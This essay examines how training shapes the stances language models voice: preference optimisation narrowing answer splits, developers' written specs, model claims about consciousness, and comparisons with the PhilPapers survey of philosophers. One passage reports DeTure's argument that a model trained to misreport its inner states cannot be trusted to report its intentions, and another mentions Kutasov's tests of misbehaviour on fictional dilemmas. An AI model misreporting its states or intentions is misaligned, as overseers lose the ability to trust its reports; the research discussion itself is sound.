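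Bhatia and colleagues found that training on two popular sets of ratings mostly preserved the stances a model had learned from example answers. In most pairs, both replies took the same position and differed in length, tone or style, so the raters' choices gave little information about which stance to prefer on immigration or abortion. The study's summary, "minimal to no value drift", is a little strong, since one algorithm raised support on climate change by 27 points. The researchers then had a model write opposing replies to 9,453 prompts. When the supportive reply always won, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains directly on the pairs, raised support on immigration by 53 points. PPO, which first trains a separate model to predict the raters' choices, hardly changed the stance, probably because it penalises movement away from the starting model. Ratings can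 therefore add a stance, but only if the raters have different stances to choose between and the penalty is weak enough.

The developer sets the written principles and can use them to brief raters or have a model judge replies against them. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes its rules as a target that it trains towards and tests models against. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human company. Many people would agree with this, but it is still a position on what makes a good life, and OpenAI put it among the root rules, which users can't switch off. Companies sometimes consult the public, philosophers or religious leaders about such rules, but they still choose whom to ask and what to write.

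Anthropic also trains Claude's character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested training material that included stories of AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. These views are again the developer's, but the model learns them as a personality that should also guide it on questions nobody listed in advance.

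### How a 60/40 split can become 95/5

Preference ratings can narrow a model's answers even when nobody wants it to take a side. Suppose a base model affirms free will in 60% of its answers and denies it in 40%. Raters compare a "yes" reply with an equally well-written "no" reply, and each picks the one they agree with. Sixty percent pick "yes", matching the model's split.

A reward model turns these choices into scores. Under the usual rule, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other, which here is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then looks for the answer probabilities $\pi$ with the highest average score, minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting probabilities $\pi_0$. The solution multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the score $r$, and rescales:

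$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},\qquad \frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{no})}=\frac{0.6}{0.4}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}=1.5^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

| Strength of the penalty ($\beta$) | Share of answers that say yes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.16 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

Preference training narrows the answers because it doesn't reward a model for matching frequencies, as text prediction does. A reply that 60% of raters prefer always scores higher than one that 40% prefer, so the model raises its score by giving the first reply more often, and only the penalty limits this shift. If the penalty is weak, raters' preferences can also reverse the majority view in the training text. If 60 in a hundred raters had picked "no", a $\beta$ of 0.16 would have cut the "yes" share from 60% to about 11%.

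This calculation assumes that training reaches the best solution and that the replies differ in stance, which Bhatia and colleagues found to be unusual. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured what happens in practice. They took Pew questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, favour different answers, and trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. Models trained on example answers alone sided with the larger group, on average, 13 to 17 points more than its share of the data. Adding DPO gave similar results. This excess was smallest, between 0 and 8 points, when DPO came before GRPO, a method that rewards answers the model has sampled.

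Training on example answers should in theory reproduce a split, and to some extent it did. The researchers' main score counts only the model's most likely answer, so a model that had learned a 70/30 split on every question would count as siding with the 70% group every time. When they scored the full answer distributions instead, the effect shrank, most of all for example answers, but did not disappear.

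Across many questions, models trained to write out their reasoning before answering agreed with each group roughly in proportion to its share of the data. But on any one question, these models put nearly all the probability on one answer, so a user who asked about a single issue would still have heard one side.

### Models before and after tuning

Early comparisons suggested that tuning had moved models towards particular groups of Americans. Santurkar and colleagues gave OpenAI's base model davinci nearly the same match score with very conservative respondents (0.772) as with liberals (0.774). Text-davinci-003, a later model tuned on human feedback, scored 0.661 with very conservative respondents and 0.721 with liberals. It matched both groups less well than davinci did, but the drop was larger for the conservatives. It also put Joe Biden's approval above 99%, higher than in any large group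 of Americans. On religion, however, the same model expressed conservative views, so its politics would have poorly predicted its answers about God.

More recent findings are mixed. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared OLMo 2, a fully open model, at four stages of training. Tuning moved its stated answer distributions closer to those in the World Values Survey but, without a statistical correction, further from two other sets of opinion data, one of them Santurkar and colleagues' Pew questions. A developer could therefore report that tuning had made the model more representative or less so, depending on the population it picked. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) studied human behaviour rather than opinions. Base models matched it better than their tuned versions did in almost every pairing, and in the Qwen family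 the gap has grown with each generation.

Some of the change is in the assistant's manner. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) put 84 prompts to the base and tuned versions of one model. The base model's continuations sounded partisan, sometimes left-wing and sometimes right-wing. The tuned model began its political answers by acknowledging that the matter was complex, then listed perspectives. This is a fair way to handle a disputed question if the list is good.

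In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) examined which answers become less common after tuning. They asked base and tuned models from eight open families for the best or most promising response to climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the replies into 48 topics. Tuned models mentioned renewable energy much more often, and nuclear power, alternative economic systems and social or political approaches less often. The odds of mentioning renewables rose most, about 45-fold, between small base models and large tuned ones. The rise in frequency is smaller. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, the tuned one would mention them in 92%.

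The same thing happened with poverty and homelessness. Tuning reduced the average semantic distance between the ideas in the answers from 0.71 to 0.59. Universal basic income and retraining became more common, while reforms of renting and pensions became rarer. Newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power again but mentioned alternative economic systems even less. Asking those models to brainstorm before they answered widened the range of ideas a little.

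The prompts asked for one best solution, often in a sentence, which leaves little room for variety, but the base models still gave more varied answers to the same prompts. Tuning is also sometimes meant to narrow answers. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of narrowing depends on the task: answers about a capital city should converge, while answers to a question with several defensible positions should cover them. According to Dhingra, current models tend to include several perspectives in one reply but give much the same reply each time. This makes omissive bias more serious, because nearly everyone who asks will get a reply that leaves out the same traditions.

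### Testing where a view came from

If a view is missing from the base model and present after tuning, tuning probably added it. But the comparison is difficult to make. When Liu, Xu and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to their untuned base models, the models chose the first option about 95% of the time or more. The models had not learned the answer format, so their choices were not evidence of any view. Open-ended prompts avoid this problem, but outsiders can't prompt the base versions of leading commercial models, because the companies don't release them.

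Tuning can also bring out a view already in the text. A question's wording can give some groups in the corpus mixture more weight, and tuning may do the same for every question at once. Raters who reward careful, well-organised prose would give more weight to people who write that way, and the model would pick up those people's conclusions along with their style. This might help explain why early tuned models moved towards the views of educated Americans, though Santurkar and colleagues did not test it.

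The clearest test is to change one part of the training and keep everything else the same, as Bhatia and colleagues did with WildChat and Alpaca. This requires being able to train the model, so people who study commercial chatbots usually have to compare developers instead, assuming that a stance one company added will be missing from its rivals' chatbots.

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of this kind between the two countries. They gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and ten American ones, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. One survey had 36 statements about values such as care, loyalty and purity. The other had 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They ran each survey 20 times in each condition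 and compared the models' average ratings with those of people in both countries. Their measure amounts to the correlation between a model's ratings and a person's, so it reflects which items each rates higher than others.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey, the lean towards Americans was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced the lean slightly. Like the American respondents, the models found homosexuality and casual sex easier to justify than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment harder to justify.

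The results have some weaknesses. The main analysis of the World Values Survey left out five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, because they refused to answer some of the questions. On the other questionnaire, the average Chinese response was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, which suggests that the questionnaire separates the two populations poorly. But the models leaned towards Americans much more strongly than the average Chinese response did.

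Shared training text and similar tuning could both help explain why models from ten Chinese developers answer like Americans. The developers are unlikely to have intended this, since China's government requires its companies' models to embed socialist values. About half of the text in Common Crawl is in English, which gives all of them a similar starting point. Haslett and colleagues point out that developers everywhere also tune models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that stressing harmlessness would by itself push ratings towards the American pattern, in which care ranks highest. If companies hired raters through the same contractors, that would also make their models more alike.

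Companies may also train their models on each other's outputs. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this, and DeepSeek's model has identified itself as GPT-4. Views can pass between models this way even when the outputs contain no opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues tuned Llama models to favour one group's opinions, then had these "teacher" models answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, on school mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They trained smaller models from three families on the answers. In every combination, the smaller models leaned towards the group their teacher favoured, even on opinion questions that the teacher's own tuning had not covered. The teachers were deliberately given strong leanings, so ordinary outputs may have a weaker effect. Still, if a company trained its model on a rival chatbot's outputs, the model could have picked up some of the rival's stances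 even if those outputs were only worked mathematics.

Agreement across companies is therefore good evidence that no single developer intended a view, but only weak evidence that the view came from web text. The same caution applies to the similar answers rival chatbots gave in the charity test. A stance one company added could have spread to the others' models, either directly or through chatbot answers posted on the web. Base models trained on text from before chatbots became common would allow a cleaner comparison.

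### Whether the AI itself is conscious

Differences between companies are more informative, and their models give widely different answers about whether they are conscious. Developers can hardly leave this question to web text, because nearly everyone who has written in the first person was conscious, so a model that follows its training text will tend to describe an inner life whether or not it has one. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) suggests that models' talk about experience may come from such human self-descriptions.

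Diacoumis reports that OpenAI changed its Model Spec from having the model categorically deny being conscious to having it express uncertainty. OpenAI considers this the more responsible approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early work on training models from written principles included some principles that told models to deny having experiences.

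DeTure also measured what models say, in about 40 conversations with each of 115 models. In each conversation, DeTure asked the model to choose a writing prompt for its own enjoyment, had it write the piece, and then asked what its thinking had been like. The table shows how often models denied having preferences at the start of the conversation and how often they denied having experience at the end.

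| Model | Denied preferences | Denied experience |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 family | 82–95% | 82–95% |
| All 115 models | 11% | 18% |

DeTure describes a "quiet consensus" among the major companies that models should deny being conscious. The figures fit this poorly, since 84 of the 115 models denied in no more than a quarter of conversations at either point, and fit better with developers having made different choices. The companies train on much of the same web, so text alone probably can't explain why Qwen 3.5 nearly always denied having preferences and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.1's answers also differ noticeably from the uncertainty that OpenAI asks for, so a written rule doesn't reliably predict what users will read.

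The wording of DeTure's survey probably made denial less likely, because before the final question it cited research on introspection in language models and invited honest self-report. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked open models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently said that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not.

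DeTure thinks that training models to deny experience is a safety problem, because a model that has learned to misreport its own states can't be trusted to report its intentions either. This argument works only if the denials are false. Kaiser and Enderby looked for signs of this using classifiers that detect what a model treats as true from its internal activations, and found no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. DeTure also credits Claude, which belongs to one of the model families in the study, as a co-author. Diacoumis makes a more cautious case for OpenAI's change, arguing that it isn't obvious whether an AI is conscious, and that if one were, training it to always deny its experience would be a serious wrong.

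An uncertain answer about machine consciousness also follows a particular population, the people who consider the question open. It disappoints both users who think a machine obviously can't be conscious and users who are sure theirs is, but it has the advantage of claiming less than a "yes" or a "no".

### How far a deliberate stance carries

A developer who trains a model to change one answer may change others. *Who Put the I in AI?* cites an experiment in which safety tuning made models less likely to attribute minds to themselves, and also to animals and natural objects. Whether fish or insects have experiences is an old philosophical question, and the answer affects how people treat them. A company that only wanted its chatbot to stop claiming feelings may have changed the chatbot's answers to that question without noticing.

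Values that developers do intend to teach don't always spread so easily. In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but made no difference in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the training was quite different from the test. Documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs also helped. This suggests that a model generalises better from reasons than from a list of correct answers.

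Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training can carry over.

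Both concerned how an AI behaves, and a position on God or free will may transfer differently to other questions. The nearest evidence comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues, who kept half of their opinion questions out of the training data. On those questions, models still moved towards the group that supplied more of the training answers. But in most cases the shift was smaller than the imbalance in the data, and it levelled off once a group supplied more than about 70% of the answers. The held-out questions came from the same polls as the training questions, so the two sets were fairly similar. A developer who tunes a model's answers on abortion should probably expect its answers on euthanasia to shift somewhat, but can't assume that its answers on personal identity will.

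### Disclosing a stance or avoiding it

Some people regard added stances as unavoidable and want developers to publish them. OpenAI says it publishes its Model Spec partly because people need a clear public framework for how models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* adds that publishing even a bad set of rules lets people argue about it and tell whether a given answer was intended. The consciousness case supports this, since outsiders can call GPT-5.1's frequent denials a departure from policy only because OpenAI had made the policy public.

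Others see an added stance as an imposition that developers should keep to a minimum. A company whose chatbot serves hundreds of millions of people has no special authority on free will, and its users did not ask to be persuaded. OpenAI accepts much of this. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it commits itself to "intellectual freedom" and asks models to avoid steering users with an agenda and to default to objectivity. A stance can also be hard to remove, which is a practical reason for restraint. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' tests, a second round of roughly balanced example answers brought every model back to an even position, but DPO needed a clear majority of opposing answers to undo a strong lean. When DPO and then GRPO followed the original examples, four of eleven Llama models never reached an even position, whatever mixture the researchers used in the last round.

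Even a developer who wants to exercise restraint has to add something. A refusal also conveys an opinion, as Santurkar and colleagues noted, and if the developer leaves a question alone, the model defaults to the majority view in its training corpus, which nobody chose. On consciousness, the model would then repeat what people say about themselves. Developers can still avoid stances that serve no purpose. For example, a chatbot has less need for a settled view on free will than on whether it has feelings for the user.

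A developer can disclose only the stances it knows about. A published set of rules would not have revealed that training on WildChat makes a model neutral on immigration or that training on Alpaca makes it supportive. To find and disclose such stances, a company would have to ask its model the same questions at every stage of training and publish the answers. Outsiders can't do this for the leading commercial models because only the companies have the earlier versions.

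## Professional philosophers as the reference

A developer that wants to choose a reference population rather than inherit one might start with professional philosophers, who spend their working lives on these questions. David Bourget and David Chalmers have twice surveyed large numbers of them. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the second and larger poll, the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Anyone who wants a model to follow philosophers will probably rely on this survey, so it matters whom it counts as a philosopher.

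### Whom the survey counts

Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 people to their survey. Of these, 6,112 held permanent or tenure-track posts in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom or the United States, in departments that offer a bachelor's degree and have at least four members. The other 1,573 worked elsewhere and had to have published at least once in an English-language venue. A professor in Seoul who wrote only in Korean was therefore ineligible, even though the first group did not need any publications.

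Bourget and Chalmers adopted this rule because they had too little information about philosophers who don't publish in English, and most of their questions came from English-language traditions anyway. They included no questions from non-Western traditions or from outside analytic philosophy, the style that dominates English-speaking departments. They looked for some, but each question had to work as multiple choice and be familiar to at least half of the people they invited. They concede they could have done more. So a developer can't learn from the survey what philosophers think about karma, or whether experts on Indian philosophy agree about it.

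Only 1,785 of the 7,685 people, or 23%, finished the survey. Some of the results could hold even if those who replied were quite unrepresentative. Of those who finished, 66.9% were atheists, and atheism would lose its majority among all 7,685 only if fewer than about 45% of the rest were atheists. Much less bias could erase a lead of a few points.

The survey gave everyone 40 main questions and a random ten of 60 additional ones, with the option to continue to the other 50. About 300 people saw a typical additional question because it was assigned to them, and another 800 saw it because they chose to continue. The results for the additional questions therefore lean towards people with the time and interest for a hundred philosophical questions.

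Respondents could accept a view, lean toward it, lean against it or reject it. The headline percentages combine those who accept a view with those who lean toward it, so the 66.9% for atheism includes people who only lean toward it. The percentages leave out anyone who skipped the question or was not familiar enough with it. That leaves about 1,770 people for the question about God but only 1,071 for Newcomb's problem. On technical questions, the results therefore describe philosophers who say they know the problem, not the whole profession.

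Respondents could also endorse several answers at once, so the ranking can depend on whether those responses are counted. In ethics, 37.0% accept or lean toward virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Deontology, which starts from duties, gets 32.1%, and consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, gets 30.6%. When only people who endorsed a single theory are counted, virtue ethics still leads with 25.0%, but consequentialism (21.4%) overtakes deontology (19.7%).

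### Lopsided questions and split ones

The table gives six results. Rows can add up to more than 100% because of the multiple answers.

| Question | Leading answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester? | yes, 81.7% | no, 13.1%; other, 5.4% |
| Is there an external world we can know about? | yes (non-sceptical realism), 79.5% | idealism, 6.6%; scepticism, 5.4%; other, 9.8% |
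| Free will | compatibilism, 59.2% | libertarianism, 18.8%; no free will, 11.2%; other, 11.4% |
| Is it permissible to eat animals and animal products? | yes to both, 48.0% | only products such as milk and eggs, 26.5%; neither, 18.4%; other, 9.9% |
| Is aesthetic value objective? | objective, 43.5% | subjective, 40.6%; other, 18.9% |
| What gives life meaning? | something subjective, 33.0% | something objective, 32.1%; life has no meaning, 16.1%; other, 23.6% |

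How much philosophers appear to agree depends partly on how finely a question divides the answers. Compatibilists think that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. Libertarians think that people have free will and that determinism is therefore false. Both camps believe in free will, though they disagree about what it is, and together they make up about 78% of respondents. A model that follows philosophers could therefore give a fairly confident "yes" when a user asks whether anyone has free will, but it should be less confident when asked whether free will is compatible with determinism.

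The last three questions in the table have no majority answer. A model could follow the largest group, but on the meaning of life that group is only 0.9 points ahead of the next. The survey's response rate was 23%, so nobody can be sure that this group is the largest in the whole profession.

### Specialists and everyone else

If a developer sent questions about God to philosophers of religion, as questions about hearts go to cardiologists, the majority answer would be the opposite of the one other philosophers give. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) cites the survey's finding that 77.8% of these specialists endorse theism, 60.8 points more than other philosophers.

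Specialists must be only about 3% of respondents, or roughly 55 people, for these percentages to fit with the 18.9% of all respondents who are theists. Sampling error alone could move the 77.8% by 11 points in either direction, but a clear majority of specialists would still be theists.

Perhaps people who study the arguments for God closely find them stronger than outsiders suppose, or perhaps the subject attracts people who already believe. If nobody changed their mind after entering the field, theists would have to be about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in it. If belief had no effect on who entered, then for every hundred entrants, the number who became theists through study would have to exceed the number who lost their faith by 61.

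Selection probably accounts for most of the gap, though a ratio of 15 sounds large. A believer has a strong reason to spend a career on the nature of God, and someone who thinks there is no God has a weak one. If specialising changed enough minds to explain the gap, the conversions would be hard to miss. Settling this would require asking students about God before they specialised and again years later, which a single survey can't do.

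Selection may have shaped the rest of the profession too, so it discredits the specialists less than it may seem to. A devout student who likes big questions can go to a seminary instead of a philosophy department. A developer who discounts the specialists' theism because they held it before entering the field should also ask how many other philosophers were already atheists when they took up philosophy.

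Prior belief is a less likely explanation in decision theory, where 73% of specialists would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, compared with 39% of all respondents. It is very unlikely that people enter the field because they already favor taking two boxes, so training probably explains more of this gap. But that training may pass on the field's habits as well as its discoveries.

Ethicists differ less from their colleagues, at least on eating meat. Bourget and Chalmers report that 48.7% of specialists in normative ethics favour vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 44.9% of all respondents. Even this small difference may change which view leads. More respondents overall favour eating meat than vegetarianism or veganism, but if ethicists chose "other" about as often as everyone else, only about 41% of them would favour eating meat.

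An earlier study by Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues, which Bourget and Chalmers cite, found a larger gap, with 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rating eating meat negatively on a moral scale. The difference in wording may explain this, since a person can think a practice is bad without thinking it impermissible. A developer who looks up ethicists' views on eating meat will find them nearly split or fairly clearly against it, depending on the survey question.

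### Whether philosophers know better

One reason to give philosophers extra weight is that they have read more about these questions. Most people have never heard of compatibilism, so they can't choose it. Philosophers have usually encountered the main positions and the standard objections to each, and have had to defend their own views against colleagues who are good at finding faults. A commenter on *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* could not see what evidence might ever support the A-theory of time, on which the present moment is objectively special. In reply, the critic was asked how much of the literature on time they had read. The A-theory had 27.2% support in the survey, and people outside the field may not know how its defenders answer the obvious objections.

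But philosophers can read widely and still be wrong. A philosopher who is wrong about free will may never find out, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and colleagues who share the philosopher's mistake won't point it out. Bourget and Chalmers write that philosophers' views might offer some guidance to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it, but that it is not clear whether philosophy does. They therefore claim only that the survey is useful to historians and to philosophers who want to know which views their colleagues take seriously. Their respondents are a little more hopeful. When asked how much progress philosophy makes, 46.6% said a little, 41.7% said a lot and 3.8% said none.

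Experts' judgements ought not to depend on irrelevant details. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgements do in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), by giving philosophers, other academics and non-academics pairs of moral scenarios in different orders. Some pairs contrasted harm as a means with harm as a side effect, as in the trolley problem. In one version, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by switching it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path.

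The order of the scenarios should not affect whether switching the trolley is wrong. But people who had just read about pushing the man judged the switch more harshly, and the effect was about as large for philosophers as for the other groups. When Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked afterwards about the general principle that using a person as a means is worse than harming one as a side effect, philosophers' answers also depended on which scenario they had read first.

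In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the philosophers had simply answered too quickly. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. The delay did not reduce the effect. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had held a stable view beforehand or who claimed expertise on the issue.

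In *How Not to Test for Philosophical Expertise* (2015), Regina Rini objects that the scenarios were too familiar. Philosophers have seen dozens of runaway trolley cases and may be recalling old debates, while other people are judging the case afresh, so the two groups are not doing the same task. This is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it doesn't explain why the order of the questions still affected philosophers' answers to cases they knew well. A developer would also be relying on philosophers' answers to these same familiar problems.

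Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgements* (2022) tested a wider range of biases, comparing expert ethicists with lay people on five. The ethicists were susceptible to some of them, but had a slight advantage over lay people in some cases. Philosophers' reactions to moral scenarios may therefore be somewhat steadier than other people's, but the difference seems too small to justify deferring to them without an argument.

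These experiments all concern quick judgements about cases, but much of philosophy depends on longer reflection. A philosopher who has worked on the mind for thirty years holds a view built from arguments, and reading the questions in a different order would probably not overturn it. The survey contains both kinds of question. Its cases include the trolley, where 63.4% would switch, and pushing the man, where 56.0% would not. A developer has more reason to trust the results where respondents draw on long study than where they react to a story. It also has reason to give philosophers' arguments more weight than the survey totals, since users can check an argument for themselves. Whether a majority view among experts is evidence of truth at all depends on further conditions, such as how independently they reached their views.

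### The views models state as their own

A model can answer a philosophical question in its own voice or say what some philosopher would answer. Only the answers it gives in its own voice show which population it follows by default.

David Freeborn's test of models on the 2020 questionnaire also compared the models with one another. Northeastern University quotes his main result, that the models "often agree with each other, even when the philosophers tend to disagree". He found this surprising because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as having quite different outlooks. In his words, the models "compress the disagreement space", so the narrowing also occurs across companies. A user who asks three chatbots about a disputed question may get the same view from all of them.

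Freeborn also found that the models favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. He wonders whether they are showing solidarity with other non-human agents, but there are simpler explanations, such as the effective altruist lean that appeared in his results and in the charity test described earlier. The models are also fairly close to philosophers here. Eating meat was the most common answer among philosophers, at 48.0%, but 44.9% chose vegetarianism or veganism. The models stand out because they agree with one another. On normative concepts, they tended to treat reasons as more basic than value, which Freeborn lists as another departure from philosophers, but few users will ever ask about that.

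An informal test from January 2025 shows how a model can follow philosophers on every question and still differ from almost all of them. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* describes asking five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, how they would answer "if you had opinions". Five of one model's replies follow, with the share of philosophers who favour each.

| Question | The model's answer | Philosophers who agree |
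|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem | switch | 63.4% |
| Vagueness | it comes from language | 52.1% |
| Truth | correspondence to the facts | 51.4% |
| Time | no privileged present (B-theory) | 38.2% |
| Zombies (physical copies of us with no experience) | conceivable but not possible | 36.5% |

Each is the most popular answer among philosophers, but if their views on these questions were independent of one another, only about 2.4% would hold all five. Their views are not fully independent, so the real figure may be somewhat different, but it is probably still small. A model that always gives the most popular answer is a poor guide to what any actual philosopher thinks, and on time and zombies it would leave out the views of more than 60% of them.

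The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports a benchmark of ethical dilemmas on which frontier models diverged. It describes Claude as the conscientious model, Grok as the obedient one and GPT as the pragmatic one. These differences are compatible with Freeborn's results if the models differ more in what they will do for a user than in how they answer a questionnaire. For example, two models could both lean towards vegetarianism, but only one might object when a user asks for help marketing a slaughterhouse.

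On the same benchmark, models showed something like the order effects found in philosophers. Models primed with rule-based ethics became much more sceptical of consequentialist arguments. Priming them with consequentialism had a weaker effect in the other direction. So a model's position in ethics depends partly on what came earlier in the conversation, and a survey that puts each question in a fresh conversation would not detect this.

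Freeborn similarly warns against calling these positions beliefs, because models often play a role set by the prompt, and their answers may be inconsistent or shift under pressure from a user. He still thinks the survey reveals the stances models express in the kind of conversation most users have with them. Song and colleagues' results on values questionnaires give some reason to doubt this, although a PhilPapers question is closer to what a user might type than an item about hedonism is.

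A developer can't make a model more philosophical just by telling it to be a philosopher. Lopez-Sola and colleagues tried this with a one-sentence prompt, and it had no effect on how good, safe, enticing or alive the models rated the world. On their longer questionnaire, which covers 119 positions on matters such as human nature and the source of morality, the prompt moved fewer positions than telling the model it was a tax accountant. Without any such prompt, the models agreed on about half of the positions. Much of their disagreement was over whether morality has a transcendent source, whether tradition is a source of knowledge and whether the group comes before the individual. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese, put the group first.

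### The views models give to philosophers

Shi and Haupt tested imitation with much more detailed prompts. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers on PhilPeople, a site linked to the survey, including the views each person had chosen to display. They told each model where a philosopher worked, where and when that person earned a doctorate, and their areas of specialisation and interest, then asked it to fill in the survey as that person. They tested GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three small open models, plus a copy of one of the small models that they had trained further.

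They placed each answer on a five-point scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and computed the variance of the answers to each question. The variance would be 0 if everyone agreed and 0.25 if half accepted and half rejected. It averaged 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. A typical answer was therefore about one step from the average for the philosophers and about two-thirds of a step for GPT-5.1, the most uniform model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers varied the most among the models, but it still assigned all 277 philosophers the same answer on ten questions.

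The models also relied heavily on philosophers' specialities. In the full survey of real philosophers, the correlation between a speciality and a view never exceeds 0.29. In GPT-5.1's imitations, it reached 0.93 between specialising in the philosophy of biology and holding the biological view of personal identity, which says that a person is a living organism and lasts as long as the organism does. The survey shows no significant link between the two. GPT-5.1's imitations also showed a correlation of 0.89 between specialising in logic and accepting logicism, the view that mathematics is part of logic. In both cases the model seems to have matched specialities to views with similar names.

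The 0.29 slightly exaggerates the contrast, because extreme correlations are more likely in small samples. For the 277 real philosophers, the highest correlation was 0.57, which is still well below 0.93 and lower than every model's highest.

Some of the stereotypes exaggerate a real pattern. In the survey, specialists in ancient philosophy are 26 points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the models' answers the gap averaged 69 points. GPT-5.1 also produced a correlation of 0.88 between specializing in philosophy of religion and theism, which Shi and Haupt count as a link it got right. But the survey's percentages imply a correlation of only about 0.27 among real philosophers, because most theists in the profession work on something else. GPT-5.1 must have produced very few theists outside philosophy of religion, whereas about one in six real philosophers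 outside that field is a theist.

Shi and Haupt ran the models at a temperature of zero, which may have caused part of this. At that setting, a model always gives its most likely answer. Suppose a model correctly gives a philosopher of religion a 78% chance of being a theist and any other philosopher a 17% chance. At a temperature of zero, it would make every philosopher of religion a theist and nobody else one. The correlation would be a perfect 1, so the model's imitations would exaggerate the difference between the two groups even though its probabilities were right.

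This can't explain the result for philosophers of biology. Only 19.1% of all respondents favour the biological view of personal identity, and the specialists in Shi and Haupt's sample were 11 points more likely than others to hold it. A model with accurate probabilities would have given the view a low probability for both groups, and at a temperature of zero it would have assigned the view to neither. So the models probably encode some false stereotypes, but the study doesn't measure how much variety they would recover with ordinary sampling. Shi and Haupt leave that test for later work.

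The models' predictions were worst on questions where personal conviction matters most. The typical error on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.11 for whether other minds exist, which hardly anyone doubts, and 0.49 for immortality. Across questions about religion, the small Llama model's error was 0.69, which is worse than answering "agnostic" every time, since that error can't exceed 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error on religion was much lower, at 0.19.

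The models also did not reproduce the correlations among philosophers' views. For example, real philosophers who are physicalists about the mind tend to be atheists, with a correlation of about 0.52. Shi and Haupt computed such correlations for every pair of questions they could, then compared the pattern in each model's answers with the pattern in the philosophers' answers. The correlation between the two patterns was only 0.16 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lower for the other models. The main divisions among philosophers spanned logic, metaphysics and the mind, while the main division in GPT-4o's and Claude's answers was largely about consciousness, as though the answers were grouped by topic.

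Shi and Haupt then tried to improve the small Llama model with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. They used 3,434 answers that 226 philosophers had given to the 2009 survey. In each pair, the better reply was the philosopher's actual answer and the worse one was its opposite, such as "reject" for "accept". On their measure, this closed 60% of the gap between the model and humans in the overall strength of the links between questions. But it also made the answers more uniform. Their variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model now gave the same answer for every philosopher.

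They suggest that there may have been too little training data, or that the method pushes a model towards a single "correct" position. The data may have made this worse, because the 2009 answers came without details of who gave them, so the model could not learn which kinds of philosopher hold which views. The easiest way to score well may have been to assign the majority's view to every philosopher, much as preference ratings can turn a 60/40 split into 95/5.

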